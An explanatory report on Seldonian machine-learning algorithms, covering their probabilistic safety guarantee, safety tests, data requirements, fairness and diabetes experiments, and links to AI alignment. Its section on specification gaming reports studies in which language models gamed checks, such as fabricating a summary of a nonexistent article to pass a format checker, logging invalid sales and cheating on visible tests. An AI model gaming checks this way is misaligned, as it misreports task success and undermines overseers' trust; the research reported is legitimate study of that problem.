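# Limits of Seldonian algorithms and their relevance to AI alignment

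## What a Seldonian algorithm guarantees

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that limits the probability of returning a model whose behaviour the user has defined as undesirable. The user also chooses the limit, and within these constraints the algorithm searches for the most accurate, or otherwise most useful, model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues presented the framework in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019) and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The three laws of robotics in Asimov's fiction forbid harm absolutely and fail, whereas the Seldonian framework works with probabilities.

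AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers in the field care about guarantees of this kind because an evaluation that finds no bad behaviour does not by itself guarantee safety, as *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and Cohen, 2024) points out. A Seldonian algorithm quantifies the risk of returning a bad model, and does so before anyone uses the model.

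Ordinary machine learning has no such number. The algorithm searches a set of possible models for the one that scores best on an objective, such as the smallest average error. A user who wants to rule something out can remove the bad models from the set in advance, but that requires knowing which ones they are. The user can also subtract a penalty from the objective, but someone must then decide how heavily to weigh it against accuracy, and the right weight depends on facts about the data that the user usually lacks. Thomas and colleagues wanted to move this work from the user, who may be a doctor or an admissions officer, to the person who designs the algorithm.

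### The formal statement

The designer must build an algorithm that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where the symbols have these meanings:

- D is the data, meaning the whole training set and not a single example from it.
- a is the learning algorithm, a function that takes in a data set and gives back a model, so a(D) is the model that comes out of training on D.
- g is the constraint function, the user's measure of undesirable behaviour. It assigns a number to every model, and a model is acceptable when that number is zero or less.
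- δ is the highest probability of an unacceptable result that the user will tolerate, often 0.05.

The training data D is the only source of randomness in the statement (any random numbers the algorithm needs count as part of D). A particular model either violates the constraint or does not, even if nobody knows which. The guarantee therefore describes the procedure, much as a 95% confidence interval describes a method of calculating intervals. If δ is 0.05 and we ran the algorithm on 1,000 complete training sets from the same source, we would expect at most about 50 of the runs to end in an unacceptable model.

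The constraint can itself contain a probability, which people often confuse with δ. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a user training a tumour classifier might define g so that a model is acceptable only if it calls a malignant tumour benign at most 0.1% of the time. The 0.1% limits how often the trained model makes this error on patients, while δ limits the chance that training produces a model that exceeds that limit.

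A user may impose several constraints, each with its own δ, but the guarantee for each holds separately. With two constraints at 5% each, the chance of breaking at least one can be as high as 10%, unless the user combines them into a single constraint.

### From data to a model, or to no model

Many different algorithms can satisfy the statement. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from Thomas's university, UMass Amherst, warns readers not to mistake its example for "the" Seldonian algorithm, but the example has the structure that most published versions share.

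The algorithm divides the data D into two parts, one for choosing a model and one for testing it. In the 2019 regression experiments, Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in the first part and 80% in the second. The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% and 60%, which the tutorial describes as arbitrary.

In **candidate selection**, the algorithm uses only the first part of the data to look for the best-performing model among those it predicts will pass the later test. It makes this prediction by applying the test's formula to that data, but with the size of the data set that the test will use. Such predictions tend to be too optimistic when accuracy and the constraint conflict, so the designers double the margin for error at this stage. They call this a hack, but it is harmless because the guarantee does not depend on how the algorithm picks its candidate. A poor pick only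 makes it more likely that the user gets no model.

The algorithm then runs a **safety test** on the held-out data. It computes many separate estimates of g for the candidate, averages them, and adds a margin for sampling error. The result is a high-confidence upper bound, which lies above the true value of g with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate.

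A safety test uses an upper bound rather than an observed average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example from language model testing. A model that produces no harmful output in 520 test prompts has an observed harm rate of zero, but at 95% confidence the result supports only the claim that the true rate is below 0.57%.

If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF). The candidate may violate the constraint, there may be too little data to show that it doesn't, or the user may have asked for something impossible, such as a model that meets two incompatible definitions of fairness.

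The split keeps the test valid. Imagine 100 models, all slightly unacceptable, and a test that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. An algorithm that searches the models for one that passes will very probably find one, so the 5% limit will not hold. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing among policies by their estimated risk, which favours estimates that understate the true risk. Fresh data remove the problem because the algorithm fixes a single candidate in advance and tests it once.

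### Exact and approximate versions

How the algorithm calculates the margin decides whether it earns the name Seldonian or only quasi-Seldonian. The strict version uses a result such as Hoeffding's inequality. For m estimates that all lie within a range of width b, the upper bound is

average + b·√(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

This guarantee holds for any distribution of the estimates, as long as they are independent and stay within the range. The formula is cautious because it uses the full width of the range even when nearly all of the estimates are close together, so a strict algorithm may need a lot of data before it returns a solution.

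A quasi-Seldonian algorithm typically uses Student's t-test, with the upper bound

average + t·s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates in the sample and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for large samples and a δ of 0.05. With 1,000 estimates, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 3.9% of the range to the average. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the range, the t-test adds about 0.5%. But the t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which for real data is only approximately true. It becomes a better approximation as the sample grows.

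Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate version because scientists rely on the same tests in high-risk medical research. They also argue that a designer should not call a t-test algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for problems where the average is exactly normally distributed, since real problems will not meet that condition. Later researchers have produced machine-checked proofs of the safety and fairness guarantees, according to UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*. Such proofs can establish that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not whether the assumptions fit the application.

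### Predicting students' grades

The best-known demonstration uses records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithm had to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters at university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from scores on nine entrance exams. Thomas and colleagues defined undesirable behaviour as a gap of more than 0.05 grade points between the sexes in mean prediction error (predicted grade minus actual grade). A model could therefore predict higher grades for one sex if that sex did earn higher grades. The constraint function was the absolute size of the gap minus 0.05, and δ was also set to 0.05.

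Three standard methods did badly on this measure. Linear regression produced a gap of 0.28 grade points, and a neural network and a random forest each produced a gap of 0.27, all to the disadvantage of women. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03 and never returned NSF, though its overall error was slightly larger.

Nobody had programmed the standard methods to favour men, and an invented hiring example in the paper's supplement shows how such a gap can still arise. Suppose one group of applicants has an average aptitude of 1 and another an average of −1, and that a résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. Because of the noise, the most accurate predictor multiplies every score by 2/3, which pulls predictions towards zero. It rates the average member of the stronger group at 2/3, which is 1/3 too low, and the average member of the weaker group at −2/3, which is 1/3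 too high. The gap between the groups' average errors is therefore 2/3, and it would remain even with infinite data, because minimising error is a different aim from closing the gap.

Penalties could also close the gap if the user happened to choose the right weight. With a weight of 0.1, the gap in the student data was still 0.26. A weight of 1.0 reduced it to 0.04, but according to the paper's interpretation of the error bars, this method exceeded the limit of 0.05 more often than δ allows.

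This experiment provides less evidence about the guarantee than one might infer from the numbers. Each student's result was predicted by a model trained on all the other students, so the 43,303 training sets were almost identical. This is a fair way to measure the gap, but it doesn't show well how often the algorithm would fail on a new draw of data. The 95% confidence is also only approximate, because the algorithm relied on the t-test.

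In a second experiment on the same records, Thomas and colleagues used classifiers to predict whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0. They tested five definitions of fairness, with 250 training sets at each of many sizes. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers always stayed below the 5% failure limit, while two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded it under at least one definition. With small training sets, though, the Seldonian classifiers often returned no model.

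### What δ does not limit

The designer sets g(NSF) at zero or less, so NSF counts as safe by definition. An algorithm that always returns NSF is therefore Seldonian, as Thomas and colleagues note, but useless. Because runs that return NSF count toward the total, δ limits the share of *all runs* that end in an unacceptable model. Among *returned models*, the unacceptable share can be higher than δ.

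In an extreme case, every candidate that the algorithm selects is unacceptable, and 5% of them pass the safety test by luck. Out of 1,000 runs, 950 end in NSF and 50 return a model. All 50 models are unacceptable, but the guarantee still holds because only 5% of the runs returned one.

More generally, if the algorithm returns a model in a fraction r of its runs, the share of bad models among those returned can be as high as δ/r. When r is 90%, that is under 6%, and the distinction hardly matters. When r is 10%, it is 50%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the same point about automated checkers of security findings, where the trustworthiness of an accepted item depends on what share of the items were good to begin with. Suppose acceptable candidates pass a test 60% of the time and unacceptable ones 5%. If half of the candidates are acceptable, about 8% of those that pass are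 unacceptable. If only one candidate in ten is acceptable, the figure is 43%.

The extreme case is also a worst case, because only candidates that narrowly miss the limit wrongly pass as often as 5% of the time. A model far over the limit will pass much less often. But a user with one data set and one returned model does not know which situation applies. The documentation of the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for these algorithms, recommends plotting how often an algorithm returns a solution alongside how often it fails, and anyone judging a returned model needs both figures. Prinster and colleagues write that a Seldonian algorithm can certify that the solution it returns meets its constraints with high probability, but this is true only if NSF counts as a solution.

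Calling NSF safe also assumes that the user has a safe fallback. Thomas and colleagues had in mind cases where the user can keep a tried method, such as a doctor's existing treatment plan. They concede that the framework may not be viable where someone must make a new decision regardless. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They leave the next step to the practitioner, who may go back to the base model, but the safety test does not show that the base model is safe.

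Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues acknowledged that the framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and that it does not prevent undesirable behaviour the user never considered. They presented their applications as proofs of principle and did not recommend the resulting models for real use. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), stated the same limits and added that it is in general impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. The researchers set out to solve the narrower problem of algorithms that misbehave because their users had no effective way to specify what to avoid.

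## Defining the behaviour to be avoided

A Seldonian guarantee covers only the constraint function g as the user wrote it. A returned model could regularly cause some other harm without violating the guarantee, so preventing harm depends heavily on how well users can turn what they want to avoid into something an algorithm can measure.

### Ways to supply g

The designer of a Seldonian algorithm has to give users some way of defining g, and the published algorithms offer several.

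For classifiers, the user can type an equation over error rates. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page that introduces the framework, gives the example |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, where FN is the false negative rate, or the share of true cases the model misses. The algorithm calculates a confidence interval for each rate and combines these intervals into one for g. In *Seldonian Toolkit*, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues describe a graphical version in which the user drags such terms together or starts from one of five ready-made fairness definitions.

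For regression, the user can instead supply a sample statistic, which is a formula the algorithm can calculate from data, such as the financial loss from a set of predictions. The function g is the expected value of this statistic.

For systems that make a sequence of decisions, the user can label past episodes. An episode might be one day of a patient's blood sugar readings, and the user marks each day on which something bad happened. The algorithm then has to show with high confidence that a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would not make bad outcomes more common than they are now:

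g(new policy) = Pr(bad outcome under new policy) − Pr(bad outcome under current policy)

This constraint is relative. If the current policy harms 10% of patients, a new policy that also harms 10% is acceptable.

The case for labels is that people can recognise harm without knowing what causes it. Almost anyone can pick out the injuries in a log of a robot's actions, even though nobody can say which connections in a large neural network would make the robot injure someone. Thomas and colleagues stress that the user doesn't need training in statistics or knowledge of which policies are dangerous.

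This argument is strong for harms that show up soon and clearly in the records. But a user can only label an outcome that has already occurred, in reality or in simulation. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. They concede that a non-expert would find it hard to write a mathematical expression forbidding this, but say that users should still be able to rule out such behaviour. UMass hopes future interfaces will accept text, speech or demonstrations, but part of the difficulty is that few people would have thought of broken fingers before the match.

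### The diabetes experiment

The framework's main medical demonstration shows how much can depend on the choice of g. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over the long term, while too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. A device called a bolus calculator recommends a dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

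Someone has to tune CF and CR to the patient. If blood sugar is already on target, the dose for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate is 6 units of insulin when CR is 10, and about 7 when CR is 8.5. For the simulated patient in this experiment, a CR of about 10 was close to ideal, and a CR of 8.5 caused frequent episodes of low blood sugar.

Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. They assumed a physician had proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. On each simulated day, the patient ate three meals of random size at random times, and the calculator used a random pair of settings from the physician's range. The algorithm could keep this arrangement or switch to one of 27 candidate policies, each drawing its settings from a region covering a quarter of the range.

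The main objective penalised any departure from a blood sugar of 108 mg/dL, with low readings counting twice as much as equally distant high ones. The constraint covered only low readings and required, with δ set to 0.05, that the new policy not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar, weighted by severity.

The algorithm evaluated untried policies by importance sampling, which reweights past episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. Here that amounts to averaging over the days whose settings fell inside a candidate's region, about one day in four. The researchers also used a rough model of the patient to reduce noise in the estimates. The algorithm tested all 27 candidates on the same data, rather than splitting the data in two as the regression algorithm does, and compensated by allowing each bound an error probability of only 0.05/28, or about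 0.2%. It returned the candidate with the best predicted performance among those that passed. The bounds came from Student's t-test, so the algorithm was quasi-Seldonian.

In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. It first returned policies with about a month of data, did so frequently from about 75 days, and always returned one by about 180 days. Without the constraint, the same algorithm often made low blood sugar more common when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low readings heavily. By about 75 days, the unconstrained algorithm was also safe at least 95% of the time, so for this patient the constraint mattered most in the first two or three months.

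Time spent with *high* blood sugar often rose. For this patient and this starting range, any change that reduced either low or high blood sugar made the other worse, and the original constraint did not limit high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues ran 32 more trials with a constraint against any increase in time above 180 mg/dL, and the algorithm returned NSF in every one. They checked all 27 candidates and found that each would either break the new constraint or do worse on the main objective, so they regarded NSF as the ideal answer.

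With the same patient, candidates and main objective, the algorithm found an improvement in treatment under one definition of harm but not under the other. When the researchers started from a different and worse range of settings, the algorithm reduced both problems, so the trade-off was not universal. They also repeated the trials on ten simulated adults with four definitions of undesirable behaviour, and the failure rate always stayed well below 5%. These results support the claim that the algorithm enforces the g it receives, but they can't show whether a given g is the right one.

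Thomas and colleagues accept this. In discussing clinical use, they ask whether a constraint should weight low blood sugar by severity, and whether it should allow a slight increase in mild episodes in return for a significant fall in high blood sugar. Someone would then have to put numbers on "slight", "mild" and "significant". They leave these decisions to the practitioner. That is reasonable in diabetes care, where doctors know the main dangers and have standard ways to measure them. It is less reasonable for a general-purpose AI system, which may cause harms that no profession has yet learned to measure.

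### Averages and rare disasters

A user can identify the right harm but measure it in a way that hides the worst cases. Suppose g is the average harm score of a language model's responses. Out of every 1,000 responses, 999 are harmless and score −1, while one is disastrous and scores +100. The average is (−999 + 100)/1000, or about −0.9, which is below zero, so the model counts as acceptable. Collecting more data would not help, because the true average is about −0.9.

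Instead of using an average of this kind, the user can define g as the probability of a severe outcome minus a tolerance. With a tolerance of one in 10,000, the same model has a g of 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009 and is unacceptable. Labelling episodes as −1 or 0 has a similar effect, since the average label is the frequency of bad outcomes with the sign reversed. However, certifying a very low probability takes far more data.

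Counting severe outcomes also discards information, because all outcomes past the threshold count the same. One of the alternative constraints in the diabetes trials measured the time spent below 70 mg/dL, regardless of how far below. It needed more data than the severity-weighted version, probably because most readings contributed nothing to it.

Another option is to average only the worst cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) includes it in a framework for training language models. In the example above, the worst 1% of responses are the disaster and nine harmless responses, with an average of (100 − 9)/10 = 9.1, so a limit of zero on this measure would rule the model out. A Seldonian algorithm could use this measure as g if its designer had a valid upper bound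 for it.

The user must also decide whom to average over. Thomas and colleagues made their guarantee for diabetes treatment apply to a single patient, because a dosing policy that helps a population on average may still harm some of its members.

### Definitions that conflict

Some reasonable definitions cannot all hold at once, including, as UMass notes, several common definitions of fairness. Simple algebra shows why for two of them, demographic parity and equalised odds. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive predictions to the same share of each group, while equalised odds requires its error rates to be the same in each group.

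Consider a model that predicts which students will succeed. It gives a positive prediction to a fraction *a* of those who will succeed and a fraction *b* of those who won't. Under equalised odds, *a* and *b* are the same for both groups. If the groups' actual success rates are p₁ and p₂, the gap between their shares of positive predictions is

(a − b)(p₁ − p₂).

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. If the success rates differ, the gap is zero only when *a* equals *b*, which means that the predictions carry no information about who will succeed.

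Allowing some gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions reduces the conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other succeed, a perfect predictor has a gap of 0.2. Thomas and colleagues allowed a gap of 0.15 in their experiment on demographic parity. A model with equal error rates could meet that limit as long as its true positive rate *a* minus its false positive rate *b* was no more than 0.75. Thomas and colleagues chose 0.15 for illustration, but in a real application, choosing the limit would mean deciding how much accuracy to give up for parity.

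Users cannot tell from a result of "No Solution Found" (NSF) alone that their constraints conflict. Thomas and colleagues list better explanations of NSF among the open research questions.

### Models that exploit the written objective

In the diabetes experiment, high blood sugar rose as a by-product. A more capable system may find ways to satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose, which AI researchers call *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. This behaviour is an example of Goodhart's law, the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

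In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. A script checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, models logged invalid sales to reach a quota. Every frontier model in the study, most released in 2025, gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with additional reasoning training gamed the specification 32% to 170% more often. Explicit instructions not to exploit the loophole reduced the behaviour substantially but did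 not eliminate it.

Suppose a user defines g as the share of tasks without a correctly formatted answer, minus a tolerance. The invented summary would then improve the model's score. Held-out data would not expose the problem, because the model would invent well-formatted answers there too. A larger data set would only increase the algorithm's confidence that g was below zero.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates the two measures by giving the agent a visible reward and keeping the safety score hidden. Frontier models often earned a high reward but a low safety score. Training smaller models further on the visible reward did not correct this. In one environment, a model scored high on safety only because it had misunderstood the task, and a low value of g may likewise have a temporary cause.

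Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, agents built on GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks as of December 2026, compared with 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Instructions also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, 33% of them cheated, and 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

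These experiments measure how often models exploit a loophole that researchers have left open, not how often real specifications contain one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence it reviewed on reward hacking as consistent but weak, and identifies behaviour under natural conditions as the main uncertainty. The finding that models exploit loopholes left open to them is still enough to cause concern about Seldonian algorithms, because candidate selection will favour a model that exploits a gap in g if doing so helps it both perform well and pass the safety test.

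### Research on the specification itself

The Seldonian framework leaves its users to define the behaviour to be avoided, and other researchers have worked directly on that problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early landmark by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes five ways in which AI systems could cause accidents. Thomas and colleagues cite it for the problem of behaviour that the user never considered. Two of the five, side effects that the objective does not mention and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective. The paper is more useful as a checklist for someone writing g than as a source of a ready-made g. A measure of side effects could serve as a constraint, though, if someone found one that was reliable and could be calculated from data.

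**Learning from human feedback** addresses cases where people can judge behaviour but not define it. Annotators compare or rate a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. This is the most direct source of a g for language models, because the learned score can replace an equation. The guarantee then applies to the learned score, even where that score is wrong. The first Seldonian application to language models uses learned cost models in this way. Chua and colleagues warn that such models can reward superficial features like tone and length. Their own method learns separate constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. In a small test using a text-based navigation game, they report fewer violations when the location of dangers changed. The approach fits the Seldonian idea that users can recognise what they don't want.

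*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that most sources of data on human preferences are compatible with many different objectives, even when the data are unlimited. The safety test can account for having too few examples, but not for this ambiguity.

**Written principles** are attempts to describe what people want in ordinary language. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Explanations may guide a model in situations nobody foresaw, which a fixed g cannot do, but they do not provide a numerical measure of behaviour. To get one, a developer could have human or AI judges count how often responses break a rule, and define g as that rate minus a tolerance. This would work better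 for the firm rules than for the explanations, and the guarantee would depend on how the judges interpret the text.

**Guaranteed safe AI**, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, is the approach most similar to the Seldonian framework because it also aims for a quantitative guarantee. Its *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, its *world model* predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, and its *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In the Seldonian framework, g corresponds to the specification and the safety test to the verifier.

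The main difference is that a Seldonian algorithm doesn't need a world model. It relies instead on data about past cases and the assumption that future cases will resemble them, which makes it much easier to build. But many harms depend on what happens after the system produces its output. Whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmful, for example, depends on the patient and what the patient does next. g can't account for this if the data contain only the text and not the outcomes. A good world model could predict the consequences of actions that nobody has tried, though Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that building one that includes human behaviour is very hard.

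Specification remains a problem in guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Level 1 is judgements by a pool of people, level 2 is natural-language rules interpreted by a black-box AI system, and level 3 is hand-written formal rules for limited properties. On this scale, labels on past episodes resemble level 1 and equations over error rates resemble level 3.

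The proposal could most easily supply a g for narrow systems, such as a DNA synthesiser that must never produce certain pathogens. For broader systems, it suggests using AI to propose specifications, criticise them, and generate cases in which two candidates conflict. A Seldonian user could do the same before fixing g. This might have turned up a day when a patient's low blood sugar improved but the high readings got worse, and the physician could then have decided whether that was acceptable.

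## What the guarantee requires of the data

Even if g captures the right harm, a Seldonian algorithm can certify a model only when it has enough data, and the certificate applies only to situations like those that produced the data.

### How many samples the safety test needs

The strict version of the safety test adds Hoeffding's margin, b·√(ln(1/δ) / 2m), to the average of m measurements with range b. If each measurement lies between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.05, a margin of 0.01 requires about 15,000 held-out samples. A margin of 0.001 requires about 1.5 million, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of m. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra samples than narrowing the margin. With the margin kept at 0.01, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement from about 15,000 samples to about 35,000.

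In practice the algorithm needs more data than this. A model that beats the user's limit by exactly the margin will pass the safety test only about half the time, depending on the sample. Candidate selection also needs separate data, so using 60% of the data for a 15,000-sample safety test requires 25,000 samples in total.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. To certify that a model fails less than once in a million uses, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion samples, even with no failures. An exact test for yes-or-no outcomes needs about 3 million failure-free trials. A model that fails once in a million uses has no failures in n trials with probability (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3 million trials. A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

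Both of these tests are rigorous, so some of the conservatism of strict Seldonian algorithms comes from the choice of inequality. Thomas and colleagues suggest replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that uses the observed variance. But no inequality can reduce the number of trials needed below the 3 million without further assumptions about the model.

A conservative test rejects many acceptable models, and the user then needs a fallback. This is reasonable when the existing system is tolerable and waiting does little harm, as in the diabetes experiment, where the wait was about 75 days. But the fallback can still do harm, which δ does not include. If the current treatment harms 10% of patients and the rejected one would have harmed 5%, more patients are harmed during the delay. A new disease may have no existing treatment to fall back on, and Thomas and colleagues doubt that the framework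 is viable in such cases.

The researchers who proposed Seldonian algorithms reject the argument that a user who is short of data should drop the constraints. They mention a weaker option, which is to return a model unless a third party could use the same data to show with high confidence that the model is unacceptable. This reverses the burden of proof, so the algorithm could return a model with any amount of data, but with very little data it would reject almost no models.

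### The price of the t-test

The main reply to the criticism that Seldonian algorithms are too conservative is that quasi-Seldonian algorithms need far less data. If the measurements in the first example have a standard deviation of 0.1, Student's t-test reaches a margin of 0.01 with about 270 samples instead of 15,000.

With a t-test, the guarantee holds only approximately, and the approximation can be very poor for rare failures. Suppose a model fails in 1% of cases, the user's limit is 0.5%, and the safety test has 100 samples. The chance that none of the samples is a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The sample standard deviation is then zero, so the t-test adds no margin and the model passes. The user therefore faces a 37% risk of this error after accepting a risk of only 5%.

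More data would solve the problem in this example, but the amount needed depends on how rare the failures are, which the user doesn't know in advance. The t-test is therefore reasonable for common, moderate harms but poor for rare disasters.

### Judging a new policy from old decisions

When a system makes a sequence of decisions, even a large log of past episodes may provide little information about a new policy, even when the episodes are reweighted by importance sampling, as in the diabetes experiment.

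Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one would choose the first action 90% of the time. Each step where the old policy took the first action gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each step where it took the second gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Multiplying each episode's outcome by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the average outcome under the new policy.

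An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. The expected weight is always 1, but the noise depends on the expected *square* of the weight (its second moment), which for one step is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

The second moment grows exponentially with the number of steps, from about 141 for 10 steps to 3×10²¹ for 100. As a rule of thumb, the number of logged episodes divided by the second moment is the equivalent number of fresh trials. About 14,000 episodes of 10 steps are therefore equivalent to 100 fresh trials. With 100 steps, the same equivalence would take about 3×10²³ episodes, more than any log will ever contain.

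Hoeffding's inequality requires even more data, because its margin depends on the largest possible weight. For 10 steps that weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. A range 357 times as wide requires 357² times as much data, which raises the requirement from 15,000 samples to 1.9 billion.

The t-test needs less data here too, but it can fail in a dangerous way. In an episode of 100 steps, a typical weight is about 10⁻²², so nearly every episode counts for nothing. The few episodes that resemble the new policy's behaviour would have enormous weights, but they are almost certainly missing from the log. The estimated harm is then close to zero, with a tiny standard deviation, whatever the true harm is. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, warn that importance sampling often produces skewed estimates with high variance. (An MDP, or Markov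 decision process, is the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions.)

Importance sampling also requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and that the user knows those chances. If the user has to estimate them from the data, the results may be biased and violations may be more frequent.

In the diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues avoided the multiplication by having the algorithm choose the insulin settings at random once a day, rather than making a random choice at every meal. The noise from the weights therefore did not grow with the number of decisions in a day. However, the patient had to accept settings that varied from day to day, because always using the same settings would have given the algorithm no information about any others.

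Fresh trials need no weights, but they require running the untested model. This may be safe in a simulator, or with a language model whose answers nobody acts on. The result then applies to real use only to the extent that the trial resembles it.

### Running the algorithm more than once

The limit δ applies to one run. If a user runs the algorithm k times, the chance that at least one run returns an unacceptable model can be as high as min(1, kδ). With a δ of 5%, this upper bound reaches 100% at 20 runs, and a company that retrains its model every month would do that many in less than two years. If the runs are independent, the chance over 20 runs is at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

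Users have an obvious reason to run the algorithm again when it returns No Solution Found (NSF). The limit of kδ on the probability that any of k runs returns an unsafe solution assumes that each test is valid by itself. That assumption fails if a user looks at the scores on the held-out data and adjusts the next candidate accordingly, because the candidate then depends on the data used to test it.

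To keep the overall risk at 5%, the user can divide it among the planned runs. For 20 runs, each gets a δ of 0.25%, and with Hoeffding's inequality each test needs exactly twice as much data as a single test at 5%. This is manageable, but if every test also needs fresh data, the 20 runs together need 40 times as much as that single test. Chandak and colleagues reused test data across successive tests and accepted the resulting error, which they found could be negligible compared with the error from ignoring changes in the environment. Thomas and colleagues list how to reuse held-out data safely as an open question.

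### When the population changes

The safety test assumes that its data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that no data point depends on another and all come from the same distribution. Suppose 15,000 measurements come from 150 patients, with 100 nearly identical measurements each. The test treats these as 15,000 independent samples and adds a margin of 0.01, but the data contain little more information than 150 samples, for which the margin should be 0.1.

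The other half of the assumption fails when the model meets different situations in use, which is known as distribution shift. Consider a model that fails for 0.5% of the people in one group and 10% of those in another. If 95% of users belong to the first group, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%,

which is within a limit of 1%. If the first group's share later falls to 70%, the rate rises to 3.35%, although the model has not changed. More data from the original population would not reveal the problem. It would only make the algorithm more confident that the rate is 0.975%.

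Real populations change like this. *Fairness Transferability* (2022) uses demographic and income data for US states to show that changes between 2014 and 2018 could make a classifier trained on the 2014 data less fair and less accurate.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a Seldonian method for cases where the user knows something about the coming change. In the simplest version, the user supplies the new share of each group, and the algorithm weights each measurement by its group's new share divided by its old one. In the example above, members of the first group get a weight of 70/95, or 0.74, and members of the second get 30/5, or 6. The weighted average is 3.35%, the correct rate for the new population, even though the algorithm has no data from it. However, the larger weights make the estimate noisier. In this example,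 it is as noisy as an unweighted estimate from less than half as many samples.

If the user knows only a range for each share, Shifty searches the possible combinations for the one with the highest upper bound on g, and returns the model only if that bound is zero or less. With a range of 5% to 30% for the second group, the worst case is again 3.35%.

In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records from 1994. The classifiers had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year while treating black and white people similarly, and the proportions of men and women changed after training. The standard Seldonian algorithms kept the rate of unfair models within their 5% limit before the change but often returned models that were unfair after it. Shifty kept the rate below 5% in both cases. It needed slightly more data than the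 standard algorithms and was about as accurate.

In a harder version, the researchers gave Shifty only ranges and chose the population within those ranges on which each model did worst. Shifty's guarantee still held, but it frequently returned NSF under some fairness constraints.

These experiments used 25 trials each, which is few for checking a limit of 5%, because even with no failures the true failure rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. The changes were also artificial, created by resampling a fixed set of records so that the method's assumptions were sure to hold. The results support the claim that Shifty works when its assumptions are true, but they don't show how often the assumptions are true.

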